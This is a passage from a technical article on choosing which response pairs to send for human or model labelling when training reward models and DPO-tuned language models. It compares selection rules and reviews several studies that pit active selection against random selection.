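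All of this relies on the logistic formula. Suppose 92% of annotators prefer the long answer at some complexity level, and the developer uses that figure to estimate the distance to the threshold. The logistic curve gives a reward gap of 2.4, while a normal curve with the same slope at the threshold gives 2.2. Choosing the wrong curve therefore misplaces the threshold by 0.2, and buying more labels at that level does not reduce this error. At a gap of 0.2, the two curves differ by less than 0.001. A developer who wants to know which answer is better but does not trust the formula should therefore label pairs with small reward gaps.

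*Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) locates a boundary without such a formula in a related task, where annotators can both classify items and compare them. Its algorithm sorts the items using comparisons and splits the sorted list into groups. It then uses binary search to find where the classification changes, taking a majority vote over several labels in each group it visits.

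### Uncertainty that more labels can remove

A reward model may predict a 50% preference because it was trained on few similar pairs or because it has learned that annotators are evenly divided. More labels reduce the first kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, but not the second, called aleatoric. A selection rule that uses only the predicted probability cannot distinguish the two.

One way to separate them is to consider several reward models that all fit the existing labels. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a score called information gain:

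information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a verdict is, and equals 1 bit for a coin flip. Suppose two equally plausible models predict a 90% and a 10% chance that the first response wins. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A label is therefore expected to provide the difference, 0.53 bits, in information about which model is right. If the models predict 51% and 49%, the average is again 50%, but the expected gain is only 0.0003 bits. Both models predict a near-tie, so a label would hardly help to choose between them.

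A rule that selects the smallest predicted gap gives these two pairs the same priority, and further labels make the problem worse. After n labels on an exact tie, the estimated gap is typically about 2/√n, or 0.2 after 100 labels and 0.06 after 1,000. Each label therefore tends to raise the tie's priority, and the rule selects it ahead of a pair with a true gap of 0.3 whose winner the model might still have wrong. Limiting every pair to one label doesn't solve this if the pool contains many similar ties, because the rule then selects another tie.

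*JUCAL* (2026), which is about classification in general, suggests comparing epistemic uncertainty with noise over a whole dataset before buying more data. More labels should help if epistemic uncertainty dominates, but if noise dominates, it may be better to measure something else about each example. For human comparisons, that could mean recording who gave each verdict, to separate groups with opposed preferences.

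### How the main rules choose

The table shows four made-up pairs. The half-width is two standard errors of the predicted gap, so the true gap should lie within the interval about 95% of the time.

| Pair | Predicted gap | Half-width | Interval | Rules that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-studied tie | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | Smallest predicted gap |
| Unsettled pair | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 to 1.1 | Zhao and Jun's greedy rule |
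| Unfamiliar pair | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 to 3.0 | Widest interval, D-optimal, information gain, InfoMax |
| Obvious win | 5.0 | 0.2 | 4.8 to 5.2 | DeltaUCB |

#### Smallest predicted gap

Uncertainty sampling, discussed earlier, selects the pair with the smallest |ĝ|, where ĝ is the predicted reward gap. Under Bradley–Terry, this is also the pair with the highest predicted entropy. The rule favors pairs near the boundary between winners and losers, so a wrong link function or careless clicks on clear pairs do little harm because those pairs are rarely selected. It does not protect against ties, contested pairs or near-duplicates.

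Zhao and Jun built a synthetic test that shows the last weakness, using a pool of 100 pairs with 15 features. Forty of the pairs have small reward gaps and otherwise differ only along one shared direction. Their feature differences have length 0.15, compared with 1 for the other pairs, so a label on one of these close pairs carries about a fortieth as much information. The smallest-gap rule selects mostly close pairs, so the labels it collects provide little information about the other directions.

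A two-stage rule first selects the prompts for which the language model's output is most unpredictable, then generates pairs of responses to them and ranks the pairs by the predicted gap in reward. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a rule of this kind, based on work by Muldrew and colleagues. But unpredictable output doesn't reliably indicate uncertainty about the reward. A request for a poem can produce thousands of different responses even if the reward model ranks poems well.

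Accounts of the second stage also conflict. *CoAct* (2026) describes Muldrew and colleagues' score as selecting the pairs with the least certain winners, while Shen and colleagues describe it as favouring the largest predicted gaps. Anyone reusing the method would need to check whether it ranks small or large predicted gaps first.

#### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained from different starting points or on different samples of the data. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty, uses the average of the members' rewards as the prediction and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. The rule selects the pairs on which the members disagree most. It works with neural networks and doesn't require a formula for how features determine the reward.

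The result depends on how the developer measures disagreement. Zhou and Biyik describe the most common measure as the variance of the predicted winner. This variance is as high when half the ensemble members predict 51% and the other half 49% as when they predict 90% and 10%, so the measure also selects near-ties for labeling. The variance of the predicted probabilities distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.0001 in the first and 0.16 in the second.

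A second problem comes from measuring each response's uncertainty separately. Many methods subtract the lowest plausible reward for one response from the highest plausible reward for the other. If each reward has a standard error of 1 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the rewards has a standard error of only 0.45, but adding the separate errors gives 2. Errors for responses to the same prompt are likely to be highly correlated, because comparing those responses gives no information about the prompt's overall reward level. Ensemble members can therefore assign different overall levels while predicting the same winner in every comparison.

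*RewardUQ* partly addresses this by adding a training penalty that keeps the two rewards in each pair centred around zero. A more direct solution is to compute the gap between the two rewards within each member, then measure how much that gap varies across members.

Training many large models is expensive, so developers often put several small networks on top of one frozen language model. Zhou and Biyik instead keep one network and track uncertainty in a small subspace of its weights, from which they can sample as many reward models as they need. They tested this on simulated control tasks rather than text. In either approach, the models can all make the same mistake. If the frozen features do not capture factual errors, every model may score the same false answer well above the alternative, and the rule will not select that comparison for labeling.

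#### D-optimal and G-optimal design

These rules come from experimental design, the branch of statistics that plans which measurements to take. Let M be the total Fisher information from the labels so far. The variance of a pair's predicted gap is then

v = xᵀ M⁻¹ x.

A G-optimal design spreads the labels so that the largest v in the pool is as small as possible. A simple step-by-step version labels the pair with the largest v each time. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of M, which shrinks the region of plausible weights. Adding one pair multiplies that determinant by 1 + p(1 − p) · v, so the step-by-step version labels the pair with the largest p(1 − p) · v.

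The G-optimal rule therefore selects the pair with the least certain gap, while the D-optimal rule also takes into account how informative the verdict is likely to be. In the table of four pairs, the D-optimal score is 0.069 for the unfamiliar pair, 0.039 for the unsettled one and 0.0006 for the well-studied tie. Both rules avoid well-studied ties, but they don't account for whether a pair's winner is already known, so they select the unfamiliar pair even though its whole interval lies above zero.

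The D-optimal rule suits a developer who wants accurate reward gaps throughout the pool. It uses the current model to identify pairs with a clear winner, and the Bradley–Terry formula to give those pairs less weight. Another version ignores the predicted preference probabilities and looks only at feature differences, so the developer can choose all the pairs before collecting any labels. Both versions favour pairs with unusual feature differences. This helps to cover rare kinds of prompt, but it can also select garbled text, so the developer should filter the pool first.

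*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies the G-optimal idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the language model's probabilities imply a reward for each response. ActiveDPO replaces the features with the gradient of that reward, which measures how the reward would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. It then selects the pair whose gradient difference is least like those of the pairs already selected. Long texts tend to have smaller gradients, which would bias the rule towards short answers, so ActiveDPO scales all gradients to the same size.

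Lin and colleagues argue that selecting data with a separate, fixed reward model wrongly assumes every language model needs the same comparisons. Their supporting theorem is about wide, fully connected networks, and they give only an argument for extending it to the transformers that language models use.

#### Zhao and Jun's design and greedy rule

If the goal is to find every winner, an uncertain gap matters only while its sign is in doubt. Zhao and Jun therefore divide the uncertainty by the size of the gap. Their ideal design chooses the share of labels for each pair to minimize the largest value of

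standard error of the gap / |true gap|.

The true gaps are unknown, so their algorithm approaches this design in rounds:

1. It collects a first set of labels using a G-optimal design and fits a rough model.
2. It chooses labels that would determine the remaining gaps to a set precision, and refits the model.
3. It drops every pair whose estimated gap is larger than that precision.
4. It halves the precision and repeats steps 2 and 3 until no pairs remain.
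5. It collects fresh labels on all the pairs it selected in the rounds, and fits the final model to these labels alone.

The last step roughly doubles the number of labels after the first stage. Zhao and Jun need it because their error bound holds only if the choice of pairs does not depend on the labels used in the final fit.

The main term in Zhao and Jun's label bound is ρ*. For any division of the labels, each gap has a ratio of its variance per label to its square, and ρ* is the smallest value that the largest of these ratios can take across all divisions. Unlike a worst-case bound, ρ* depends on the actual gaps in the pool. In the earlier example with 100 kinds of pair and one near-tie, ρ* is about 900, whereas dividing the labels evenly gives a largest ratio of about 40,000. Zhao and Jun also prove that when no gap exceeds 4, any method that is reliable on all such problems needs at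 least about ρ*/7 labels, times a factor for the confidence level.

The full bound has other terms that can be enormous. With the paper's constants and 95% confidence, the first stage alone would take more than 230 million labels in that example. The theorem also assumes that there are no exact ties, that the features and link are correct, and that the developer knows a lower limit on the link's slope. The bound is more useful for deciding how to divide labels than for estimating how many to collect. In their synthetic test, Zhao and Jun start with five labels per feature.

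Their greedy rule is much simpler. It selects the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the interval − |ĝ|.

The score is how much the interval has to shrink before it excludes zero. A negative score means the winner is already clear at the chosen confidence level. For the four pairs in the table, the scores are 0.1 for the well-studied tie, 0.5 for the unsettled pair, −0.2 for the unfamiliar pair and −4.8 for the obvious win. The rule can be applied without knowing the minimum slope, but the intervals lose their formal guarantee because the choice of pairs depends on earlier labels.

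This rule, too, eventually wastes labels on exact ties. Their scores shrink as labels accumulate but usually stay positive, so once the other pairs are settled, the remaining labels go to ties. A developer can prevent this by dropping a pair once its half-width is below the earlier tolerance of 0.2. That takes about 400 labels if the pair shares no features with others, and fewer if it does.

#### Dueling-bandit rules

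In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly compares two options and tries to find the best one. In Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the options are responses to a prompt from 30 language models. The paper tests three such rules:

- InfoMax selects the pair with the widest interval for the preference probability, regardless of which responses seem good.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two plausible sets of rewards from the model's uncertainty, and compares the top response in one set with the top response in the other.
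- MaxMinLCB finds each response's lowest plausible chance of winning against any other response. It selects the response for which this figure is highest, and pairs it with the opponent that gave the figure.

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB are designed to avoid choosing poor responses, so they tend to compare two strong ones. In the earlier example, where the responses have true rewards of 2.0, 1.9 and 0, double Thompson sampling will almost always compare the top two once the reward model estimates these values even roughly. That is sensible if the developer only wants the best response, but it means buying labels for a pair on which people split 52–48.

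#### Large-gap rules

Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules that favor clear differences instead. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws two plausible sets of rewards and compares the top response in one with the bottom response in the other. DeltaUCB selects the two responses with the largest plausible gap, which is the upper limit for one reward minus the lower limit for the other. Both rules would usually compare one of the responses worth 2.0 and 1.9 with the one worth 0.

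The rules follow the Delta Learning Hypothesis, proposed by Geng and colleagues in 2025, that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is. DPO pushes a language model towards each recorded winner and away from the loser. Over 1,000 labels, the better response wins about 525 times when people compare the top two, a lead of 50, and about 880 times when they compare the best with the worst, a lead of 760. Large-gap pairs therefore give a language model a more consistent signal, though they show less about where people change their minds.

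When the predicted gap between two responses is large, the annotator often tells the developer nothing new. At a predicted gap of 5, the model's predicted agreement rate is 99.3%, so if the prediction is right, a human label carries only about 0.06 bits of information. The developer could often use the reward model's prediction instead of collecting the label. Human labels are more useful when a large gap is plausible but uncertain, and DeltaUCB selects some such pairs because it uses the optimistic end of each interval.

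A language model produced the labels in *ActiveUltraFeedback* by scoring each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The experiments therefore show how the selection rules behave with a consistent judge, but not with human annotators who answer carelessly or disagree about what they want.

### Practical choices

#### Batches and diversity

Annotation companies work in batches, so the learner usually selects many pairs before it receives any new labels. Taking the highest-scoring pairs can fill a batch with near-copies of one pair. Suppose a close pair's predicted gap has a variance of 4. The first label reduces that to 2, but the tenth label on the same kind of pair reduces it only from 0.40 to 0.36. Lin and colleagues avoid this by updating their matrix of selected gradients after each choice within a batch, which requires no label. A D-optimal rule can do the same using the predicted value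 of p.

Shen and colleagues use a faster approximation. They score each pair by how much the determinant for the whole candidate pool depends on it, then take the pairs with the highest scores. A pair with many near-copies in the pool gets a low score, because the near-copies cover the same direction. But two copies of a rare pair can still enter the batch together.

They tested batches of 125 to 1,000 comparisons. Their D-optimal rules did better with smaller batches, and the other rules showed no clear trend. If each round takes two days, collecting 10,000 labels takes 160 days in batches of 125 (80 rounds) and 20 days in batches of 1,000 (10 rounds), so the extra efficiency of small batches may not be worth the delay. Chaudhuri and colleagues' two-batch result also suggests that a few large batches lose little efficiency if the formula is correct.

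#### Starting data

Early predictions can be badly wrong. With fewer labels than features, a logistic regression can usually fit every label perfectly, and without a penalty on large weights its predicted gaps grow without limit. If a pair has a true gap of 1 but a predicted gap of 4, the D-optimal rule undervalues its label by a factor of 11, and the smallest-gap rule may never select the pair. Starting with a random sample and penalizing large weights reduces this risk, and the pilot labels can serve as that sample.

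D-optimal design also cannot rank batches that have fewer labels than there are features. With 4,096 features and 500 labels, for example, the determinant of the information matrix is zero whichever pairs the batch contains. Shen and colleagues describe a Bayesian version that adds a small amount of information in every direction to represent prior beliefs. They also test a version that includes the information from earlier labels.

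Including some random pairs in every later batch is a useful safeguard, because they can reveal cases where the reward model is confident but wrong and that the selection rule would never select.

#### Comparisons across prompts

Annotators can also compare responses to different prompts. Five hundred prompts with ten responses each give 22,500 pairs within prompts, but about 12.5 million pairs in total. Shen and colleagues found that comparisons across prompts usually made learning more efficient, especially for the entropy rule. The larger pool contains more pairs that differ greatly in their features but have similar rewards. Comparisons across prompts also show how reward levels differ between prompts.

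However, Shen and colleagues used an existing reward model as the annotator, and a reward model can score any two responses. A person may find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than a good explanation of tax law, so human labels could be much noisier. If margins fell by half, a close pair would need about four times as many labels, which could cancel the gain. A developer who only needs to rank responses to the same prompt also doesn't need to know how score levels differ between prompts. Before changing the whole collection, a developer could run a small pilot to compare agreement rates on same-prompt and cross-prompt pairs.

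#### Frozen or fine-tuned features

Design rules need a list of features, and a common choice is the output of the layer just before the reward score. If the rest of the network is frozen, these features stay the same and the information from old labels remains valid. Zhao and Jun freeze the language model in their tests on real preferences so that their theory applies to the part they train.

Fine-tuning can improve the features, but the developer then has to recompute x and p for all the old pairs after every round. As a compromise, Shen and colleagues freeze the language model and retrain a small network on top of it, which takes only a few minutes for 10,000 labels. They suspect the last layer works well for selection because the language model's features are already close to linear in the reward. Liu and colleagues caution that researchers have not fully studied how well such approximations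 work for deep networks.

The choice of starting model may matter more than the selection rule. *RewardUQ* finds that a model's size and initialization have the largest effect on the quality of its predictions and uncertainty estimates. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose language models, and the paper suggests that many would have done better with one already tuned for reward modelling. Any rule based on predicted gaps or uncertainty inherits its model's errors, so a developer should improve the model before comparing elaborate rules.

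### Matching the rule to the target

The table assumes that the developer has already dealt with shared biases and opposed groups among the annotators.

| Rule | Target it suits | Noise it can handle | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest predicted gap | Right winners on typical pairs when the link is unknown | Careless errors on clear pairs | Spends labels on exact ties, contested pairs and near-duplicates |
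| Ensemble spread in the gap, or information gain | Less overall uncertainty in a neural reward model | Ties and noisy pairs, if the models predict the noise correctly | All the models may share a blind spot |
| G-optimal design | Accurate gaps throughout the pool | Similar noise on all pairs | Labels unusual pairs whose winners are already clear |
| D-optimal design | Accurate feature weights when the link is known | Noise that follows Bradley–Terry | Undervalues pairs whose gaps the early model overestimates |
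| Zhao and Jun's greedy rule | Right winner on every pair in a short list | More noise near ties, but few exact ties | Keeps labelling exact ties unless it has a tolerance |
| Double Thompson sampling, MaxMinLCB | Best response to each prompt | Moderate noise among the top responses | Labels near-ties between strong responses |
| DRTS, DeltaUCB | Training pairs for DPO | Heavy noise near ties, because they avoid close pairs | Pays for verdicts that the model could already predict |

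## What experiments comparing active and random selection found

Researchers have compared many of these rules with random selection, and their results conflict. The results depend on the rule, the model being trained, the responses available for selection and the source of the labels. Most of the experiments used labels from another model instead of human annotators.

Early experiments showed little benefit from active selection. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons of short clips, choosing the clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. In tests with simulated labels, this rule performed worse than random selection on some tasks. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving found that ensemble selection did no better than random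 selection. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and Gleave and Irving suspected that its members were too similar because they all came from one language model.

The table shows the designs of four more recent trials.

| Trial | What the researchers trained | Source of labels | Labels per run | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | Reward models and fine-tuned language models with 8 billion parameters | A language model as judge | About 60,000 | Five for two of the rules |
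| Shen and colleagues | Small reward networks on frozen language-model features | An existing reward model | 125 to 1,000 per round | Five |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | Three reward models and three GPT-5 models | About 10,000 | Three |
| Zhou and Biyik | Reward networks for simulated control tasks | Simulated annotators, and stored human labels | 68 | Twelve, or five with human labels |

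### Reward models

The largest comparison is *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each of about 60,000 prompts, each selection rule picked two responses from those of 30 models. The judge, Qwen 3 235B, scored both on a five-point scale, and the response with the higher average score won. The rules differed only in which responses they compared.

Melikidze and colleagues trained a new reward model on each set of pairs. They tested it on RewardBench 2, a public test of whether a reward model favours the right responses in areas such as facts, mathematics and safety. The model scored 0.290 before training. They also fine-tuned a language model on each set of pairs with DPO and averaged its scores on four other benchmarks. That average was 0.506 before fine-tuning. The table gives the gains over these starting scores, along with the average difference between the judge's scores for the winner and the loser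 in each pair.

| Rule | Score difference within pairs | Reward model gain | Fine-tuning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | +0.230 | +0.016 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 3.32 | +0.318 | +0.111 |
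| Always the same two Qwen models | 1.63 | +0.100 | +0.137 |

The last two rows are fixed recipes, not active rules. Finding the best and worst of 30 responses requires the judge to score all of them. The Qwen recipe needs no labels because it assumes that the model with 32 billion parameters always beats the one with 0.6 billion.

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as significant. By that standard, DRTS and DeltaUCB did better than random selection, while double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB did worse. InfoMax improved on random selection by slightly less than 0.02.

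The advantage of DRTS and DeltaUCB disappeared when the researchers repeated the selection and training with five random seeds. DRTS then averaged +0.277 and DeltaUCB +0.282, about the same as the +0.278 for random pairs. In a separate five-seed test, the original UltraFeedback pairs averaged +0.298.

Tuning probably explains part of the difference. The researchers chose settings for each active rule's reward-predicting ensemble using RewardBench 2 itself, while random selection has no such settings. The grid had twelve combinations, and the best of twelve equally good settings would score about 1.6 standard deviations above average by luck. The standard deviation for DRTS was 0.025, so luck alone could raise its average of 0.277 to about 0.32, slightly more than the published figure. For DeltaUCB, the standard deviation was 0.011, so luck would raise its average of 0.282 only to about 0.30,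 well short of the published 0.339. The researchers also picked different settings for reward modelling and fine-tuning, and the repeated runs may have used the ones meant for fine-tuning.

Active selection also only modestly reduced the number of labels needed for reward models. About 40,000 actively selected pairs gave the same benchmark score as the complete dataset without active selection, which was 1.5 times as large. Given the repeated runs, even that factor is uncertain. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more for reward models than a large difference in quality. The Qwen recipe supports this, since its pairs differed more in quality than random pairs but produced by far the worst reward model. A reward model trained on answers from only two sources may learn to recognise their styles instead of what makes an answer good.

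Shen and colleagues found a clearer benefit from active selection. They compared random selection with seven other rules on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, using responses from three language models. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, and each rule chose from 20,000 of the possible pairs. They then measured how well the new reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was. The reward model that supplied the labels also supplied the correct ranking.

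Shen and colleagues report that the two D-optimal rules learned fastest and varied much less from run to run than the other rules. The set-up suited D-optimal rules, which need each batch of labels to cover every direction in the feature space. The last layer of the reward network had only 64 features, so even the smallest batch, of 125 labels, could do this. Doubling the layer to 128 features, slightly more than the number of labels in the smallest batch, made little difference in batches of 500.

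Zhao and Jun also report that both of their algorithms consistently beat existing methods on real preference datasets and synthetic data. The gains were in reward model accuracy and best-of-N sampling. The synthetic test favoured their rules because its pool contained items that mislead the smallest-gap rule.

Zhou and Biyik's control experiments show how much the result can depend on the model that estimates uncertainty. They compared five such models on 12 tasks, including simulated walking and moving through a maze. Each model started with eight labelled pairs and then received 60 more, chosen at random or by information gain from a pool of 150,000. They scored each model by its fit to 3,000 test pairs, averaged over training.

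| Model of uncertainty | Active minus random |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 |
| Laplace approximation | +0.04 |
| Sampling of the last layer's weights | +0.03 |
| Zhou and Biyik's subspace method | +0.01 |
| Dropout | −0.02 |

The first three gains are statistically clear, but the last two differences could be due to chance. The ensemble gained the most from active selection, but only because it did so badly with random pairs. The subspace method scored about 0.04 higher with random pairs than the ensemble did with active ones, so in this trial a better model helped more than a better selection rule.

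The benefit of active selection also depended on the rule for choosing pairs. When Zhou and Biyik chose pairs by ensemble disagreement or by the entropy of the average prediction, active selection no longer helped their two best models. They then trained controllers for the tasks using the different reward models, and the controllers performed about equally well, so the gains in fitting preferences did not carry over to behaviour.

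### Fine-tuned language models

The main result of *ActiveUltraFeedback*, that one-sixth of the data is enough, concerns fine-tuning. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs. This result is much more robust than the one for reward models. Over five seeds, the average gain was 0.114 with DRTS and 0.101 with DeltaUCB, compared with 0.046 with random pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* treats a difference of 0.008 as significant.

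More than half of the total gain came from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Without it, the average gain was 0.083 with DRTS and 0.036 with random pairs, so DRTS's advantage does not depend on that benchmark.

It is less clear that the labels produced the advantage. The Qwen recipe gave the best fine-tuning result without any labels. Large-gap rules also choose pairs whose winner the selecting model can usually predict. Training on the same DRTS pairs with the predicted winner in place of the judge's verdict would show how much the judge contributed. If the result were nearly as good, the benefit would come from choosing which pairs to train on rather than which to label, and a developer would save almost the whole labelling budget.

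The training method mattered about as much as the choice of pairs. IPO and SimPO are variants of DPO with different loss functions. In separate five-seed tests, apparently on the original UltraFeedback pairs, IPO gained 0.106 and SimPO 0.095, compared with 0.035 for DPO. Random pairs also did much better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO, but only with a large dataset. DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed among the best rules and reached their top scores with fewer pairs, while the Qwen recipe lost much of its advantage.

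Lin and colleagues report that ActiveDPO outperformed the existing selection methods they tested across several language models and datasets. Its selection rule favours variety over large differences in quality.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* reached the opposite conclusion. Its experiments used online DPO, in which the model in training writes the responses, a judge labels some pairs, and the model learns from those labels before writing more. They included no separate reward model, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward-model data.

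The only active rule tested was a version of the two-stage rule based on Muldrew and colleagues' work that favours large predicted differences in reward. After training, the judge compared the trained model's responses with the starting model's, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won. Across all combinations of model, judge and prompt set, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 cases and active selection in 10.

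| Judge | Comparisons | Random higher | Active higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, a safety reward model | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and the paper concludes that active selection offers no consistent gain. But with GPT-5 judges, random selection led in all six cases, by 3 to 19 percentage points. With the full GPT-5 model as judge, random selection reached a win rate of 54.7%, while active selection reached 49.0%, no better than the starting model.

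Win rates can also be misleading. In one run with the Beaver judge, the model's responses shrank from about 200 characters to nothing, yet its win rate rose above 70%. The researchers therefore also tracked average accuracy on standard benchmarks. With Gemma-2B, Beaver and prompts about harmlessness, accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points under random selection and did not fall under active selection. The spread between runs is consistent with a collapse in just one of the three random runs.

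The researchers suggest that active selection may prevent such collapses in fragile models. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations under random selection and in three under active selection. With so few runs, that difference could easily be due to chance. Each cycle of querying and training also took 20.2 times as long under active selection (181 seconds instead of 9).

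### Why large-gap rules gave opposite results

Both fine-tuning studies tested rules that favour large predicted differences in reward. These rules more than doubled the gain from random pairs in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, but gave no consistent improvement in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Differences in study design could explain the conflicting results.

| | *ActiveUltraFeedback* | *Random Is Hard to Beat* |
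|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | 30 models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters | The model in training |
| Source of the predicted difference | A separate ensemble built on a strong reward model | The model in training |
| Prompts | One pair from every prompt | Those with the least predictable output |
| Measure of success | Fixed benchmarks | Win rate according to the judge that supplied the labels |

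The range of responses is probably an important difference. With 30 models of very different sizes, a rule can pair an excellent answer with a terrible one. Responses from a single model are more alike, so even the largest difference between them may be small. Melikidze and colleagues tested this by limiting DRTS to their 15 largest models, which hurt performance substantially. Using only the five largest and five smallest models worked almost as well as using all 30.

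The source of the prediction may matter just as much. In DPO, the predicted reward of a response depends on how much its probability has changed since training began. At the start, every response has a predicted reward of zero, so a rule that selects pairs with the largest difference in predicted reward cannot rank them.

Later in training, the rule tends to choose pairs that the model already separates well. DPO scales each update by 1 minus the model's predicted chance that the recorded winner wins. That factor is 0.5 when the predicted difference is zero and 0.12 when the model favours the winner by 2. So if the judge agrees with the model, a pair with a predicted difference of 2 changes the model only about a quarter as much as a tied pair.

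Smaller updates would explain why the active rule often produced lower win rates and, in some settings, fewer collapses, because they leave the model closer to its starting point. With GPT-5-mini as judge and harmlessness prompts, active selection gave a lower win rate but slightly better benchmark accuracy for all three models. The explanation comes from the DPO formula, and the experiments don't test it directly. It also doesn't apply to *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where a separate model chose the pairs and the language model had not yet learned to separate them.

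The opposite results are therefore compatible. Large-gap pairs seem useful when the pool contains very good and very bad responses and another model can already tell them apart, but much less useful when a model has to choose among its own similar responses.

### How noisy the labels were

None of the four trials in the first table had people label pairs that an active rule had just chosen. This makes it hard to apply the results to human comparisons, because models make different kinds of mistakes from people.

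The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* gives essentially the same verdict every time it sees the same pair, and its scores are fine-grained enough that it declared no ties in a test on about 60,000 pairs. Its labels therefore have an absolute margin of 1 on every pair, which is an extreme case of bounded noise. Results with such labels are weak evidence about the saving at β = 1, where human comparisons usually fall.

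The judge's verdicts can be consistent and still be wrong. On AlpacaEval, they matched human verdicts only 62.7% of the time. When two responses are almost equally good, the judge's verdict may depend on a trivial difference, and repeating the comparison will not correct the mistake. This may be one reason double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB did badly. The responses in each of their pairs differed by less than 0.3 points on the judge's scale, so small quirks of the judge could have determined many of the labels.

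Human labels would change how the rules compare. Settling a near-tie takes many human labels but only one from a consistent judge. If the labelling model used by Shen and colleagues always favoured the response it scored higher, the saving they measured could shrink with human annotators, because D-optimal rules tend to select uncertain comparisons. Human noise should harm large-gap rules less, because people mostly agree on clear differences, and in fine-tuning it might even increase these rules' advantage over random pairs. Both predictions are inferred from how the rules choose pairs, and these trials do not test them.

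Zhou and Biyik come closest to testing the effect of noise. Their simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model and mislabeled roughly 5% to 15% of pairs. With these labels, active selection helped three of the five models. They then repeated the experiment with stored labels from human crowdworkers. None of the five models fitted these labels well, and active selection did not beat random selection for any of them.

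This fits the theory of Mussmann and Liang, in which the saving shrinks as the error rate rises. Zhou and Biyik instead suspect that the crowdworkers had different preferences, which a model of a single annotator cannot represent. Repeated labels from the same people would help distinguish these explanations.

Experiments that use stored labels also limit the selection rule to pairs that somebody has already labelled, and usually provide no way to get a second label for a pair. They cannot show whether people become less accurate when a rule sends them one difficult comparison after another.

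### How the results compare with the theory

The modest saving for reward models in *ActiveUltraFeedback* is close to the factor of 1.4 calculated for a known link, but this is probably a coincidence. The calculation relies on choosing near-ties, which the best selection rules in the experiment avoided.

The poor results of double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB also make sense, because both rules tend to pair strong responses with each other. The judge gave even the losing responses an average score of about 4.6 out of 5. Training on these pairs gives a reward model few examples of bad answers, which it has to recognise on RewardBench 2. Melikidze and colleagues note that this finding contradicts much earlier work, which treated preference collection as a search for the best response.

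InfoMax chose responses from small, older models unusually often, because their quality was hard to predict. Its reward model did about as well as one trained on random pairs, but its fine-tuned language model did worse. Like the ensemble that Gleave and Irving tested, InfoMax's ensemble shares a single language model among all its members, so its uncertainty may be a poor guide to where the model is wrong. DRTS and DeltaUCB also use the ensemble's predicted rewards, so they depend less on its uncertainty.

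The success of large-gap rules is harder to explain with the theory. Under Bradley–Terry, a label on an obvious win carries little information, yet DRTS and DeltaUCB did at least as well as random pairs for reward models and much better for fine-tuning. The theory assumes that the same model chooses the pairs and learns from them. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the selecting ensemble was built on an existing reward model with 4 billion parameters, while the new reward model started with a score of only 0.290. A label that the first model could easily predict could still carry a lot of information for the second.

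The active rules therefore benefited from preference data that others had already collected, which random selection did not use. The comparison is fair for a developer who already has a good reward model and wants to train another. It probably overstates the benefit of active selection for someone starting in a new domain, such as a rare language or a medical speciality, where no good reward model exists.

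The experiments also leave mostly untested one of the larger predicted savings, which comes from labelling rare kinds of prompt more often. *ActiveUltraFeedback* gives every prompt exactly one pair, so it can't produce this saving, and it lists the choice of prompts as future work. Shen and colleagues' rules could skip prompts, but only among the 500 drawn at random in each round. A kind that makes up 0.1% of prompts would be missing from about 60% of those rounds.

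## Running a fair trial against random collection

A developer can spend an early part of the budget comparing active querying directly with random collection, because no one can predict from published trials how much active querying will save for a particular pool, reward model and group of annotators.

### Two arms from one pool

Suppose a developer expects to need 20,000 random comparisons. For the trial, the developer could collect 2,000 labels for an active arm, where the selection rule picks the pairs, and 2,000 for a random arm. Both arms use the same pool and start from the same pilot labels. The developer then trains one reward model on each set, with the same starting network, settings and number of training steps, and compares the two models on separate test pairs. All 4,000 labels remain useful as training data whichever arm wins, so the test is the trial's main added expense.

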